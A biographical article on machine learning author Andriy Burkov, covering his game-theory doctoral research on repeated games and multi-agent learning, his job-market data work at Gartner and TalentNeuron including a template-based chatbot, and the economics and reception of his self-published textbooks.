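# Andriy Burkov: from a Université Laval PhD to machine learning author

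## From Sevastopol to a doctorate at Université Laval

Andriy Burkov (born 1980) is a machine learning practitioner and author in Quebec City, Canada. Machine learning means building programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing their rules by hand. Burkov led a machine learning team at the research and advisory firm Gartner and became widely known through his self-published "Hundred-Page" textbooks. He often publicly criticises inflated claims about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. He is equally sceptical of warnings that AI will take over. That debate often concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. Burkov's research training was in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend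 on what other people decide.

Burkov described his early career in *Andriy Burkov, Author of The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book* (2019), a podcast interview with the self-publishing platform Leanpub. He grew up in Crimea, which belonged to the Soviet Union until he was eleven and then to independent Ukraine. He later left Ukraine, and he describes his family as ethnic Russian. He took a master's degree in computer science at Sevastopol State University, leaning towards network engineering. He says the city had no electricity for three of his undergraduate years, and he did his mathematics homework by candlelight. Students signed up for the computer labs one hour at a time, with others waiting for the machines.

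During his last two years there, he also founded a web portal with weather forecasts, horoscopes, online games, forums and chat. After the dot-com crash, his investor lost faith in internet business and they closed the site. Burkov later thought this was a mistake, because the market recovered within a few years. He decided to move somewhere an online business would be easier to run. He first considered France, but its residence rules seemed daunting. He then learned that Quebec had a fairly simple application for French-speaking immigrants, and he arrived in Quebec City in 2005.

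Burkov's French was too weak for a job in IT, so he enrolled in a graduate programme at Université Laval, although he had told himself in Ukraine, "University - never again." In his first term he asked several professors about a master's degree with a paid internship. They could find money, but not right away. One of them sent him to Brahim Chaib-draa, who might be able to pay him from the first day. Chaib-draa directed the university's laboratory for multi-agent systems, in which several decision-makers act in one environment and each one's result depends on what the others do. He supervised Burkov's master's and then his doctorate. Burkov told Leanpub that a lot in anyone's path is accident or chance.

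### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

The prisoner's dilemma appears throughout Burkov's academic work. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Pommey's *Game Theory*, a set of university lecture notes, uses the payoffs below, where the first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
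| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 earns more by defecting whatever player 2 does, getting 5 instead of 3 if player 2 cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if player 2 defects. The same is true for player 2. So both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by cooperating. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own.

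The picture changes in a repeated game, where the same players meet in the same situation many times and can reward or punish each other's past conduct. To compare endless streams of payoffs, game theorists use a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1 that sets how much the next round counts relative to the present one. A stream v₀, v₁, v₂, … then has the average value

(1 − γ)(v₀ + γv₁ + γ²v₂ + …)

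where the factor (1 − γ) keeps the result on the same scale as a single round. One can read γ as patience. One can also read it as the probability that the game goes on for another round, which is the reading Burkov and Chaib-draa came to prefer for machines, since a machine may break down at any moment.

Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3. Defecting gives 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5(1 − γ) + γ, or 5 − 4γ. Neither player gains by defecting if 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, or γ ≥ 1/2. So the threat alone can sustain cooperation between two entirely selfish players if there is at least a 50% chance of another round.

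### The master's thesis: learning while others learn

In that calculation the players know all the payoffs and each other's strategies. Burkov's master's thesis, *Adaptive Dynamics Learning and Q-initialization in the Context of Multiagent Learning* (2007), dealt with players who have to find out what works by playing.

For a single learner there is a standard method, Q-learning. The learner keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s it can be in and every action a it can take there. The number estimates the total discounted reward of taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move the learner collects a reward R, lands in a new state s′, and corrects the entry:

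Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how much each new experience changes the estimate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the true values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks towards zero. But their proof assumes that the environment's rules don't change.

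Other learners break that assumption. Playing rock works well against someone who favours scissors, until that person notices. The table then holds average rewards earned against an opponent who no longer plays that way. Size is also a problem. One robot on a 23 by 23 grid has 529 possible positions, two robots have about 280,000 combinations of positions, and each additional robot multiplies the count again. Burkov also complained that most algorithms of the time tried to converge on the Nash equilibrium of a single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means learning to defect forever.

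His Adaptive Dynamics Learner (ADL) handles opponents that change their strategies by applying ordinary Q-learning to the recent history of play. Each state records what every player did in the last few rounds. If an opponent adapts in some regular way, its next move depends on recent play, so the history helps to predict it. Because Q-learning counts future rewards too, ADL can also learn to favour moves that bring little reward now but draw the opponent into a position where it loses later. Tesauro's earlier algorithm, Hyper-Q, was also designed for adapting opponents, but it tracked the opponent's probabilities directly and needed about 100,000 discretised strategies for rock-paper-scissors. In Burkov's tests, ADL used the last three rounds, which gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible histories in the same game.

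Burkov ran ADL on games from GAMUT, a standard test suite, against two adaptive algorithms. Adaptive Play Q-learning samples the opponent's recent moves and plays a best reply. Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent shifts its mix of actions step by step in the direction that raises its payoff. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, where equilibrium play earns zero on average, ADL's average payoff settled clearly above zero against both. The result against Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent is slightly less impressive because that algorithm was designed to use the opponent's exact probabilities, and Burkov had it estimate them from past moves.

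Results against opponents that do not adapt are easier to judge because one can calculate the best possible score. ADL fully exploited strong biases in these opponents' play but mostly missed a mild one. In rock-paper-scissors, against a player who chooses one action 60% of the time and the others 20% each, the best reply earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per round, and ADL earned 0.4. Against a 50/25/25 mix, the best possible score is 0.25, which ADL also reached. Against a 40/30/30 mix, it is 0.1, but Burkov reports only 0.02 for ADL.

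When two copies of ADL played the prisoner's dilemma against each other, they ended up cooperating, while the two older algorithms settled on mutual defection. This makes sense because only a player that remembers the last move can use a strategy such as tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move). All the evidence is experimental. Burkov offered no proof that ADL converges, and said a theoretical analysis needed considerably more research.

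The thesis's other contribution addresses the size problem. It applies to tasks in which each agent has a goal to reach and every step adds a penalty, such as robots crossing a shared floor. Each robot first solves the problem as if it were alone, which takes little computation. The first time the learner meets a combination of positions, it fills in the table with values from this solo plan instead of zeros. The method assumes that other robots can only get in the way, so the solo plan never overestimates the total penalty. Burkov proved that the starting values are therefore admissible (never too pessimistic) and monotonic (consistent from one step to the next), two properties that Koenig and Simmons had shown in 1996 to make single-agent Q-learning tractable. He expected, rather than proved, that the same speed-up would carry over to many agents, and then tested it. The assumption also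 excludes tasks where robots help each other, such as carrying a load that neither can lift alone.

With two robots on the 23 by 23 grid, learners that began from zeros had explored about 250,000 joint states after 400,000 trials and had found no equilibrium. Learners that began from solo plans had explored about 10,000, and reached an optimal equilibrium in 99% of tests. With four robots the gap widened:

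| Grid | Starting values | Trials until solved | Joint states explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | Zeros | 1,150,000 | 5,640 |
| 3 × 3 | Solo plans | 150,000 | 3,700 |
| 5 × 5 | Zeros | No solution | More than 350,000 |
| 5 × 5 | Solo plans | 155,000 | 7,000 |
| 9 × 9 | Zeros | No solution | More than 40,000,000 |
| 9 × 9 | Solo plans | 160,000 | 11,000 |

The number of trials in the solo-plan rows stays nearly the same as the grid grows, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. Burkov kept the start and goal cells the same on all three grids, so a larger grid mostly added cells that the robot had no reason to visit. When he moved the goals further away in the two-robot version, the number of states explored grew roughly in proportion to the distance, which is still very good for this kind of problem.

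One side experiment shows that the learners did more than replay their solo plans. Burkov penalised both robots if they arrived at different times, but gave them no "wait" action. A robot that was ahead learned to drive into a nearby wall, which kept it in place for one step while the other caught up. When no wall was nearby, the robots did not try to synchronise.

### The 2010 algorithm

For his doctorate, Burkov moved from learning to computation. He studied which outcomes selfish players can sustain in a repeated game when the payoffs and the discount factor are known, and what exactly each player should do. Burkov and Chaib-draa (2010) presented the main result in *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* at AAAI, one of the leading AI conferences, in Atlanta that July.

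The subgame-perfect equilibrium in the title is stricter than a Nash equilibrium. Its strategies must remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history of play, including histories those strategies would never produce. This requirement excludes empty threats. In the prisoner's dilemma above, permanent punishment is credible because defecting is the best reply to someone who defects. Burkov and Chaib-draa change the payoffs so that it is no longer credible. Player 2 now gets −2 when both defect, but −1 when cooperating with a defector. The pair of "punish forever" strategies is still a Nash equilibrium if the players are patient enough. But if player 1 defected, player 2 would lose more by punishing than by continuing to cooperate, and player 1 can see that in advance.

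Earlier methods covered parts of the problem. Littman and Stone had a fast algorithm for two players who care only about their long-run average payoff, which means a discount factor γ arbitrarily close to 1. Judd, Yeltekin and Conklin could handle any fixed γ, but only for strategies without randomisation, and only if a single round of the game had at least one equilibrium in such strategies.

Burkov and Chaib-draa's algorithm searches the space of payoffs, where each point lists what every player gets on average. It relies on a theorem by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti from 1990. Any equilibrium payoff splits into what the players get today and what the strategies promise them from tomorrow on, and the promise must itself be an equilibrium payoff. The set of equilibrium payoffs is the largest set that can supply its own promises in this way. The algorithm starts with a set that is certainly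 too big and cuts it down:

1. Enclose every possible payoff in one hypercube (for two players, a square). Its sides run from the lowest payoff in the game to the highest, so from 0 to 5 in the example above.
2. Test each cell. A cell survives if the solver can find an action for each player today and a promise w, taken from the cells that remain, which together produce a payoff inside the cell and leave nobody wanting to deviate.
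3. Discard the cells that fail, and test the others again, since some of them may have relied on promises that have just disappeared.
4. When a full pass removes nothing, cut every cell in half along each side (into four, for two players) and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when the strategies read off from the cells deliver the intended payoffs to within a chosen error ε, and no player can gain more than ε by deviating.

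The condition about deviating in step 2 is an inequality for each player i:

(1 − γ) × (payoff today) + γwᵢ ≥ (1 − γ) × (best payoff from deviating today) + γ × (worst remaining payoff for i)

With cooperation today, a promise of 3 and a worst punishment of 1, this becomes 3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, the same inequality that gave the threshold of 1/2. But at the start of a run, the worst payoff in the square is 0, which is a harsher punishment than any real equilibrium could deliver, so cooperation would pass the test with γ as low as 0.4. The threshold rises to 1/2 only as the low cells are removed. Errors of this sort always keep too many payoffs, so the final set still contains every true equilibrium payoff that the test can recognise.

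Again with γ = 1/2, no pair of strategies can give both players close to 5, the payoffs at one corner of the square. Even if they cooperated today for 3 and could promise each other 5 forever after, the average would be 4. Once the cells are small enough to separate 4 from 5, the corner cell fails its test. This lowers the most they can promise each other, so the cells next to the corner fail in turn.

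The test is a mathematical program, a list of equations and inequalities that standard software can solve or show to have no solution. If players do not randomise, the program is linear and the algorithm tries each combination of actions. Randomising is harder because a player will only mix between two actions if both are worth the same, so the program has to make them equal by attaching a different promise to each. Burkov and Chaib-draa handle this with a mixed integer program, in which yes-or-no variables record which actions each player uses. This version can miss some equilibria that involve randomising. Another version finds a set containing every subgame-perfect payoff, but the players need a random signal that all of them can see, such as a public coin toss. The last two versions stay linear only for two players.

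The surviving cells also yield the strategies. Each cell becomes a state of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. The state stores the actions that passed the test. If the players follow them, the automaton moves to the cell that contains the promised payoff. If one player visibly deviates, it moves to the cell that is worst for that player. Because there are finitely many cells, a program with limited memory can run the strategy. The procedure also provably finishes. With cells of side l, nobody can gain more than 2l/(1 − γ) by deviating, so halving the cells often enough brings the gain below ε.

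Burkov and Chaib-draa tested the algorithm on games whose equilibria were known or easy to work out. In rock-paper-scissors, it approached the correct payoff of zero for both players. They also tested a duopoly in which two firms earn 10 each if both show restraint, but either could earn 15 by abandoning restraint alone. Abreu had proved in 1988 that restraint is possible only if γ exceeds 4/7. With γ = 0.6, the algorithm kept the restrained outcome, and the automaton was equivalent to the punishment scheme Abreu had proposed. Burkov and Chaib-draa wrote that nobody had computed such a scheme by algorithm before.

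In the battle of the sexes, a game with two players and two actions each, reducing the error twentyfold, from 0.5 to 0.025, increased the running time more than a hundredfold, from 15 seconds to 1,750. All five test games had two players and at most three actions. With three or more players, the program for randomised strategies is no longer linear and becomes very hard to solve. The method is general and carefully proved as a method for small games, but the experiments give little reason to think it would scale.

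In the 2019 interview, Burkov described his biggest doctoral contribution as an algorithm that "computes a Nash equilibrium in repeated games". This simplification is understandable for a podcast, but it understates the paper's result. The algorithm approximates the whole set of payoffs that credible strategies can sustain, and then supplies those strategies. Finding just one Nash equilibrium of a repeated game is easy if one already has an equilibrium of the single round, because playing it in every round is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means always defecting.

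### The survey and the reach of the work

Burkov was explaining the field to others well before he wrote his textbooks. He and Chaib-draa wrote an introduction to stochastic games, which extend repeated games to situations that change from round to round, for a French book on Markov decision processes. It is listed as the fourth chapter in the table of contents that accompanies another chapter of the book, *Programmation dynamique avec approximation de la fonction valeur* (Munos, 2008).

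A longer piece, the thirty-page survey *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2013), appeared online in *The Knowledge Engineering Review* in March 2013. Economists had already surveyed repeated games several times, but Burkov and Chaib-draa added attention to artificial agents, which have limited memory and computing time and so need strategies that have a finite description and can be computed. The survey covers the folk theorems, which establish what payoffs patient players can sustain, and discusses how far such results are usable under those limits.

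In it, Burkov and Chaib-draa also criticize their own field. They write that computer scientists had mostly used repetition to give learning algorithms time to settle, usually on behaviour that ignores the past. An agent that behaves this way plays each round as if against new opponents, so it misses the better outcomes that reward and punishment make possible. Their examples of this use of repetition include a 2009 paper of their own.

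In 2019, Burkov said he was proud of the AAAI paper and estimated that it was cited about a dozen times a year. He told Leanpub that perhaps a dozen people in the world would read it and appreciate the contribution, and that his first book had given him much more satisfaction than the doctorate.

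## Industry work at Fujitsu, Gartner and TalentNeuron

Burkov's first industry job was at Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company. A project manager there, a former doctoral student of Chaib-draa's, invited Burkov to join while he was still finishing his doctorate. Fujitsu planned to build an innovation centre in Quebec City, with support from the government and from Japan, and the manager thought an early start would help Burkov's career once the centre grew. Burkov told Leanpub that the centre took much longer to set up than expected. After two years it had barely begun, many people had left, and he felt he had not been doing the work he wanted.

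In the same interview he seemed to date the invitation to 2007 and his next job to "2013, I guess", which does not fit a two-year stay. His LinkedIn profile, which the recruitment site Stackforce copied in early 2026 under the title *Andriy Burkov*, lists him at Fujitsu from January 2011 to April 2013, directly after his research post at Laval. These dates also come from him, but they fit the rest of the story. He started his doctorate in 2007, so he probably confused that with the invitation. At Fujitsu he worked on research contracts for Defence Research and Development Canada, mostly on software assistants and on combining data from several sensors. From April 2011 he also applied machine learning to large collections of text for the innovation centre.

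Burkov then saw that WANTED Analytics, a Quebec City company with about 30 employees, was looking for a data analyst. The company downloaded job advertisements from the internet and sold large employers an analysis of the labour market. He sent a link to his LinkedIn profile, passed the interview and started in April 2013.

### Changes of owner

By 2019 Burkov had worked for three companies "without leaving my office" because his employer kept being acquired, and a fourth followed. CEB (2015), an American firm that sold advice on business practice by subscription, completed its purchase of WANTED on 4 November 2015. Gartner (2017) completed its purchase of CEB on 6 April 2017, in a deal worth about $2.6 billion. On 2 February 2023 Leeds Equity Partners (2023), a private equity firm in New York, announced that it had bought the WANTED business, by then called TalentNeuron, from Gartner. TalentNeuron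 had more than 700 clients at the time.

Burkov worked under CEB for 17 months and under Gartner for almost six years. His LinkedIn profile lists both periods as Gartner, for a total of a little over seven years. AI Speakers Agency's *Andriy Burkov* credits him with more than eight years of leading teams at Gartner, which is too long by either count. The agency also calls him a former Director of Data Science at Gartner, while most other pages call him a machine learning team leader. His LinkedIn profile gives both titles for the same job. Leanpub introduced him in February 2019 as a senior data scientist leading a team, so he may have received the director title later.

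The TalentNeuron name came from another company, which CEB had already bought in February 2014, according to Hunt Scanlon's *CEB Acquires Talent Neuron* (2014). Burkov described it as an Indian firm similar to WANTED, but with staff doing much of the work by hand. CEB hoped the firm would learn from WANTED how to automate that work. He also said that Gartner had once considered buying WANTED and decided it was too small. Gartner later acquired it anyway as part of CEB, and realized this only after the deal.

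### From advertisement to data

Employers used the product to decide where to look for people with particular skills, how much to offer them and how long the search might take. Burkov described how it worked in the Super Data Science Podcast episode *LLMs and Agents Are Overhyped, with Dr. Andriy Burkov* (2025). About 35,000 to 40,000 small programs, which he calls robots, collect job advertisements every day from company websites and job boards. Each robot follows fixed rules for one website, such as which link to click and where to find the job title. For most of his time there, Burkov's team worked on turning the downloaded text into entries that a database can search and count.

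Here is an invented example. A delivery company in Chicago advertises for a "front-end wizard" who will "excel in JS" and "build reports in Excel". The system might store this:

| Field | In the advertisement | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | "Front-end wizard" | Code for web developers |
| Skills | "JS", "Excel" | JavaScript, Microsoft Excel |
| Salary | "$90–110K" | 90,000 to 110,000 US dollars a year |
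| Industry | "We deliver parcels across the Midwest" | Courier services |
| Time online | Appeared 3 March, gone 14 April | 42 days |

If the company posts a slightly different version on a job board, the system also has to recognise the duplicate. Otherwise it would count one vacancy as two.

Hand-written rules are enough for some of this. For example, a list of synonyms can turn "JS" into "JavaScript". The word "excel" is harder because it appears here once as a verb and once as a skill, and each new rule for telling them apart needs its own exceptions. A programmer could have the system count "excel" as a skill only when it is capitalized, but that fails on "Excel in a friendly team!" Excluding "Excel" before "in" would fix that case but fail on "use Excel in your daily work".

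With machine learning, people instead label sentences by whether "excel" is a skill in each, and an algorithm uses those examples to fit a model that decides from the surrounding words. From about 2018 or 2019, Burkov's team adapted BERT, a language model from Google, for this kind of task. BERT is good at sorting text into categories, though it cannot hold a conversation or write text. The team also used such models to predict a company's industry from its description of itself.

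The salary extractor covered about 25 languages, including Chinese, Japanese and Russian, and each once needed its own labelled examples. More recent models work across languages, so the team could add a country by training on the examples it already had. Burkov said that ten years earlier he would have thought this crazy.

An employer can use thousands of job advertisements together to see what companies offer web developers in Chicago and how that compares with other cities. These figures are indirect, since an advertised salary may differ from what the new employee gets, and an advertisement may disappear because the company cancelled the job rather than filled it.

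The age of the collection also mattered, because with only two or three years of data it is hard to tell a lasting decline in an occupation from a brief recession. WANTED had been storing advertisements since October 2002, and CEB put the total at more than 1.2 billion in 2015. Burkov told Leanpub that the company could see who had hired for which skills in 2002, 2005 and 2019, and use those changes to predict how occupations would develop. A new competitor can't easily recreate the archive, since companies take advertisements down. Burkov gave the example of Google, which had only just begun to index job advertisements. Comparisons over such a long period need some care, because a company that collects from more websites each year will find more advertisements even if hiring stays the same.

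### Language models as temporary parts

The robots needed constant maintenance because a small change to a website could break one, and a developer then had to open the script and find out why. Burkov's team later built a system that creates the robots automatically. It starts from a company's home page, finds the careers section and the list of jobs, and writes rules for extracting the title, location and date. Then it opens the advertisements and does the same for the descriptions. By March 2025 it could handle at least half of the websites without human help.

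A system like this has to make many small decisions, such as whether a link leads to the careers section or whether a piece of text is a job title. Burkov spoke of five, 10 or 15 places that each need a model. His team had four people, and training all those models before testing the idea might have taken years. Instead, they used a large language model in each place and prompted it to make that decision. This quickly gave them a working prototype. They then identified the weakest parts and replaced them with models trained for the specific task.

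They had to replace some of them because errors accumulate. Suppose the system makes 15 decisions, all of them must be right, and a mistake in one does not affect the others. If each decision is right 85% of the time, the whole process succeeds with probability

0.85¹⁵ ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. With 99% accuracy at each step, it succeeds about 86% of the time. Burkov had at first expected that writing instructions for language models would largely replace training. He concluded that its advantages were limited to the beginning of a project. He was talking about the models of early 2025, and a team using stronger ones would have fewer parts to replace.

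### The chatbot

Burkov's best-known claim about his work at TalentNeuron is that he built a chatbot that does not hallucinate. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no basis in its sources. The podcast's host introduced the chatbot as deliberately built without large language models, but Burkov corrected this during the interview, explaining that a language model interprets the customer's question but does not write the answer.

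Suppose a customer asks for the average salary of a nurse in San Francisco. The chatbot works like this:

1. A language model turns the question into a structured request, with separate entries for the occupation, the place and the information wanted.
2. The system matches each entry to TalentNeuron's own categories, so that "nurse" becomes a particular occupation code.
3. It displays these categories, so the customer can see how it understood the question.
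4. It retrieves the figure from the same database that customers can search without the chatbot.
5. It puts the figure into a sentence that someone wrote in advance, such as "The average salary for a nurse in San Francisco is ...".

The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Burkov guessed that this might reduce hallucinations from 20 or 30% of answers to 1 or 2%. He wanted none at all. (The podcast's written summary credits his chatbot with this method, but in the interview he presents it as the option his team went beyond.)

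The claim is convincing for the answer itself, even without test results, because the language model cannot make up a number. It can still misinterpret the question. If it takes "JS" to mean Java, the customer gets a real figure for the wrong skill. The displayed categories make that mistake fairly easy to spot, but they help less when the model leaves something out. A customer who asked about part-time nurses would have to notice that "part-time" is missing.

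Burkov accepts that such errors happen and that the job data can also be wrong, but he doesn't call these mistakes hallucinations. He uses the word for a number that may or may not match what the customer asked for, with no way to tell. His claim of "zero hallucination" therefore allows for mistakes, and he gave no figures for how often the chatbot misreads a question.

The design also gives up most of what people like about chatbots. The chatbot can only answer questions that someone anticipated and the database covers. It can report a nurse's salary, but it can't explain why salaries rose or discuss whether a hospital should recruit elsewhere. Burkov said that companies such as OpenAI and Google could never write templates for everything their users ask. This seems a good trade for a product that answers a limited range of questions about jobs, especially if customers use the numbers to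 set budgets.

### After TalentNeuron

Burkov stayed at TalentNeuron as machine learning lead after the sale to Leeds Equity Partners. According to his LinkedIn profile, he left in March 2025, the month the podcast appeared. The speakers' agency still lists him at TalentNeuron, as did his Leanpub author page, *Andriy Burkov*, in June 2026. Both are probably out of date, because his LinkedIn profile gives an end date and two newer positions. He very likely no longer works there in late 2026, although the copy of the profile is from early that year and he could have returned since.

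In May 2025 he became an adviser to MindsDB, whose software lets programmers use machine learning through SQL, the standard language for querying databases. He said he would help decide on the product's features and host webinars about it. In June he founded ChapterPal in the Quebec City area. Stackforce labels him a "Co-Founder", but the profile lists no company that he founded with anyone else. At ChapterPal he gives himself ten job titles, including chief executive, web designer and database administrator, so he seems to have been running it alone. The skills he lists for the job include "copy-pasting" and "vibe-coding", which means having a language model write the code.

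## The self-published textbooks, 2018 to 2025

In the autumn of 2018, while leading his team at Gartner, Burkov realised that he had not finished any of the half-dozen machine learning books in his bedroom. He told Leanpub that they were too thick for people who fit their reading around work, children and sport. He complained about their length in a LinkedIn post and added that if he ever wrote a machine learning book, it would have 100 pages. He did not intend to write one, because his thesis had shown him how hard it is to write something readable and he knew that publishers often pay authors at most 10% of each sale.

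The post got about 1,000 likes and several hundred comments. Most commenters thought such a book was impossible, arguing that the long books were long for a reason. Others said they would buy it because they would never get through 1,000 pages of mathematics. Burkov's parents told him he had nothing to lose by trying a few chapters.

He wrote three chapters, about 30 pages in all, with an introduction, the basic mathematics and the most important algorithms. To his surprise, not much seemed to be missing. He still had to cover neural networks, ways of combining models, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data. He put the chapters on a website where readers could subscribe, and added the others as he finished them.

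The writing took about three months, and by the end the mailing list had about 10,000 people. About 60 readers sent corrections and suggestions, many of whom commented on almost every chapter. Burkov relied on these readers instead of a professional copy editor, though he said he would probably have paid for one if he had known how successful the book would be.

### Read first, buy later

Burkov (2019) published *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book* under his own name on 13 January 2019 and described it as the first "read first, buy later" book. Anyone can read the whole text online, and he asks readers to buy it only if they find it useful.

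This depends on readers' honesty, but it is also good advertising. When the book went on sale, Burkov could announce it to 10,000 people who had been able to read it chapter by chapter. He estimated in February 2019 that people had read it more than 10,000 times in its first month, though this figure measures readership rather than sales.

Demand for printed copies continued despite the free version, and some people sold counterfeits. Burkov told the Super Data Science Podcast that his only library at home is a collection of counterfeit copies of his own books.

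### What a copy earns

Burkov asked his subscribers what a hardcover should cost, and about 400 answered. He ignored every suggestion below the $12 it cost to print a paperback, and the rest averaged about $35. By his account, Amazon leaves the author 60% of the list price and then subtracts the printing cost:

author's share = 0.6 × price − $12

At $35 he would have earned $9 a copy. But he had decided to charge $15 for the electronic version, and he saw no reason to earn less from the same content on paper. Solving 0.6 × price − 12 = 15 gives a price of $45, $10 more than his readers had suggested.

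The formula also shows that he should have ignored more of the suggestions. Amazon first takes 40% of the price, so the book breaks even at $20, not $12, and at $15 he would have lost $3 on every copy.

He made an exception for India, where he charged $25 and kept about $5. Readers there still found that expensive. A lower price would have meant thin paper, poor binding and no colour, or almost no income for him. He also worried that resellers would ship cheap copies to Europe and the United States.

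Translations usually meant working with a publisher. Chinese, Russian and South Korean firms contacted him soon after the book came out, offering four- or five-page contracts that typically lasted five years. They offered royalties of 8 to 12%, and he often got close to 12%. In most countries the percentage applies to the list price. European publishers apply the same percentage to the price they charge bookshops, usually about half the list price. The table compares his editions with translations that pay a 10% royalty.

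| Edition | List price | Calculation | Author's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon paperback | $45 | 0.6 × 45 − 12 | $15 |
| Indian edition | $25 | Burkov's estimate | About $5 |
| Translation outside Europe | $20 | 0.1 × 20 | $2 |
| Translation in Europe | $20 | 0.1 × 10 | $1 |
| Russian translation at a low price | $6 | 0.1 × 3 | $0.30 |

The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of self-publishing, because a publisher pays for the translation, printing and distribution. Still, Burkov would have to sell 15 copies of a $20 European translation to earn as much as he does from one Amazon paperback. He tells people who ask that self-publishing is worth it in every language they know.

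He accepted the Russian terms because he is Russian and wanted his parents to be able to buy a book with his name on it. He still insisted on a list price of at least about $10, because he didn't believe anyone could produce a decent book for $6. He planned to publish the French edition on Amazon himself. A published French author had offered to translate it for pleasure and a credit on the cover, and Burkov would check the translation.

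He was equally strict about electronic editions. Many Android and Kindle reading apps could not display mathematics properly, so other authors inserted their equations as pictures, which stay the same size when the reader enlarges the text. Burkov found this ugly and refused to do it.

An electronic copy can now earn him more than a paperback did in 2019. Leanpub pays authors 80%, so he earns $32 when a reader pays the suggested $40 for *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book* and $16 when a reader pays the $20 minimum. For a time he also sold *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book (Charity Edition)* there and gave half of his earnings from it to charity.

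### What the first book teaches

After an introduction and a chapter on mathematical notation, the book covers five standard algorithms: linear regression, logistic regression, decision trees, support vector machines and k-nearest neighbours. Later chapters deal with preparing data, testing models, neural networks, and harder problems such as learning from very few examples.

Chapter 4 explains what most of these algorithms have in common. Suppose a courier wants to predict delivery times and has two examples: 1 km took 2 minutes, and 2 km took 4 minutes. The model is time = w × distance, and the algorithm has to find w. It needs three parts:

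- A **loss function** measures the error on one example. Here it can be the squared difference between the predicted and the actual time.
- An **optimisation criterion** combines the errors into one number to minimise. The average here is ((w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²) / 2, which simplifies to 2.5(w − 2)².
- An **optimisation routine** searches for the best w. Gradient descent starts with a guess and repeatedly moves downhill by a fraction of the slope, which is 5(w − 2). If the guess is 0 and the fraction is 0.1, w goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches the correct answer of 2.

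A neural network can learn the same way, but it may have millions of numbers to adjust instead of one. Explaining the scheme once therefore saves a lot of space. Not every algorithm originated this way, though. HackerNoon's *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book Review* notes that people invented decision trees and k-nearest neighbours by intuition and worked out the criteria later.

Burkov kept the book short mainly by choosing methods that had proved useful in practice. The last chapter names what he left out, including topic modelling, genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), which he had studied for his master's thesis.

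He also moved material out of the book to a wiki that he could update after publication. QR codes in each chapter link to the wiki's code, papers and further explanations. Even so, the main text of *The Hundred-page Machine Learning Book* ends on page 136, and booksellers list lengths of 141 to 160 pages.

### Reviews and use in universities

Peter Norvig, a research director at Google who co-wrote the best-known AI textbook, called the book a solid introduction for readers who understand that these are "the first 100 (or actually 150) pages you will read, not the last". Burkov quotes this on the sales page, together with praise from Aurélien Géron and Gareth James, who wrote popular machine learning textbooks.

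James thinks almost anyone willing to invest the time could follow the book, but HackerNoon's reviewer, a mid-career data professional, advises against it for readers who are not comfortable with calculus, statistics, probability, vectors and matrices. The reviewer liked its efficiency and range but wanted more diagrams, and warned that it has little for people looking for detailed applications or programming examples. Burkov wrote the book because he never finished long ones, but the reviewer took months to get through it.

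A reader on the book site StoryGraph was harsher. In *A review by nomi97*, the reader praises the chapter on unsupervised learning but calls the part on deep learning "almost unreadable" and warns that beginners who start with this book might not go on to another.

Other readers liked the book much more. A machine learning engineer with two years of study and practice wrote in *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book Book Review* that he wished he had owned it when he started. stephenraddison, in *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book, Andriy Burkov, self-published, 2019*, compared it to classic short monographs such as Kolmogorov's on probability.

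Much of the disagreement depends on how much the reader already knows. Norvig was concerned about what people read after the book, while the critics were more concerned about what they had read before it. The book seems to work better as an overview for people who know some of the field than as a first introduction, although Burkov also recommends it to beginners.

Burkov, who is both author and publisher of *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book*, says in a later description that thousands of universities use it and that it exists in 11 languages. Some universities certainly recommend it, but "use" can mean very little. *Principles of Machine Learning (STATS 302)* (Misir, 2025) lists Burkov's first two books among more than 100 reference works for a course at Duke Kunshan University in China that has no mandatory textbook. Another course's reading list, *Textbooks*, offers the first book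 as an option for students who "need something concise".

### Machine Learning Engineering

Burkov had not planned a second book. He thought that if he kept writing about machine learning, the first book's hundred-page length would look like a trick. Then the Covid pandemic kept him at home and he wanted a project, so he wrote one about how to apply machine learning in a business, which he considered a separate subject.

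Burkov published the 310-page *Machine Learning Engineering* on 8 September 2020 through his own publishing company, True Positive Inc. (Burkov, 2020).

In her foreword to *Machine Learning Engineering*, Cassie Kozyrkov, then Chief Decision Scientist at Google, contrasts the book with most textbooks, which she says teach people to build ovens when a business usually needs someone who can cook. The business has to decide what is worth making, find ingredients, test recipes and serve the dish to millions of people, even when the truck brings potatoes instead of rice.

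PrometheusRoot's *Machine Learning Engineering*, a page on an anonymous book site, lists the stages that Burkov covers. With a spam filter as the example, they might look like this:

1. **Framing the problem:** decide what counts as spam, and whether losing a real email is worse than letting spam through.
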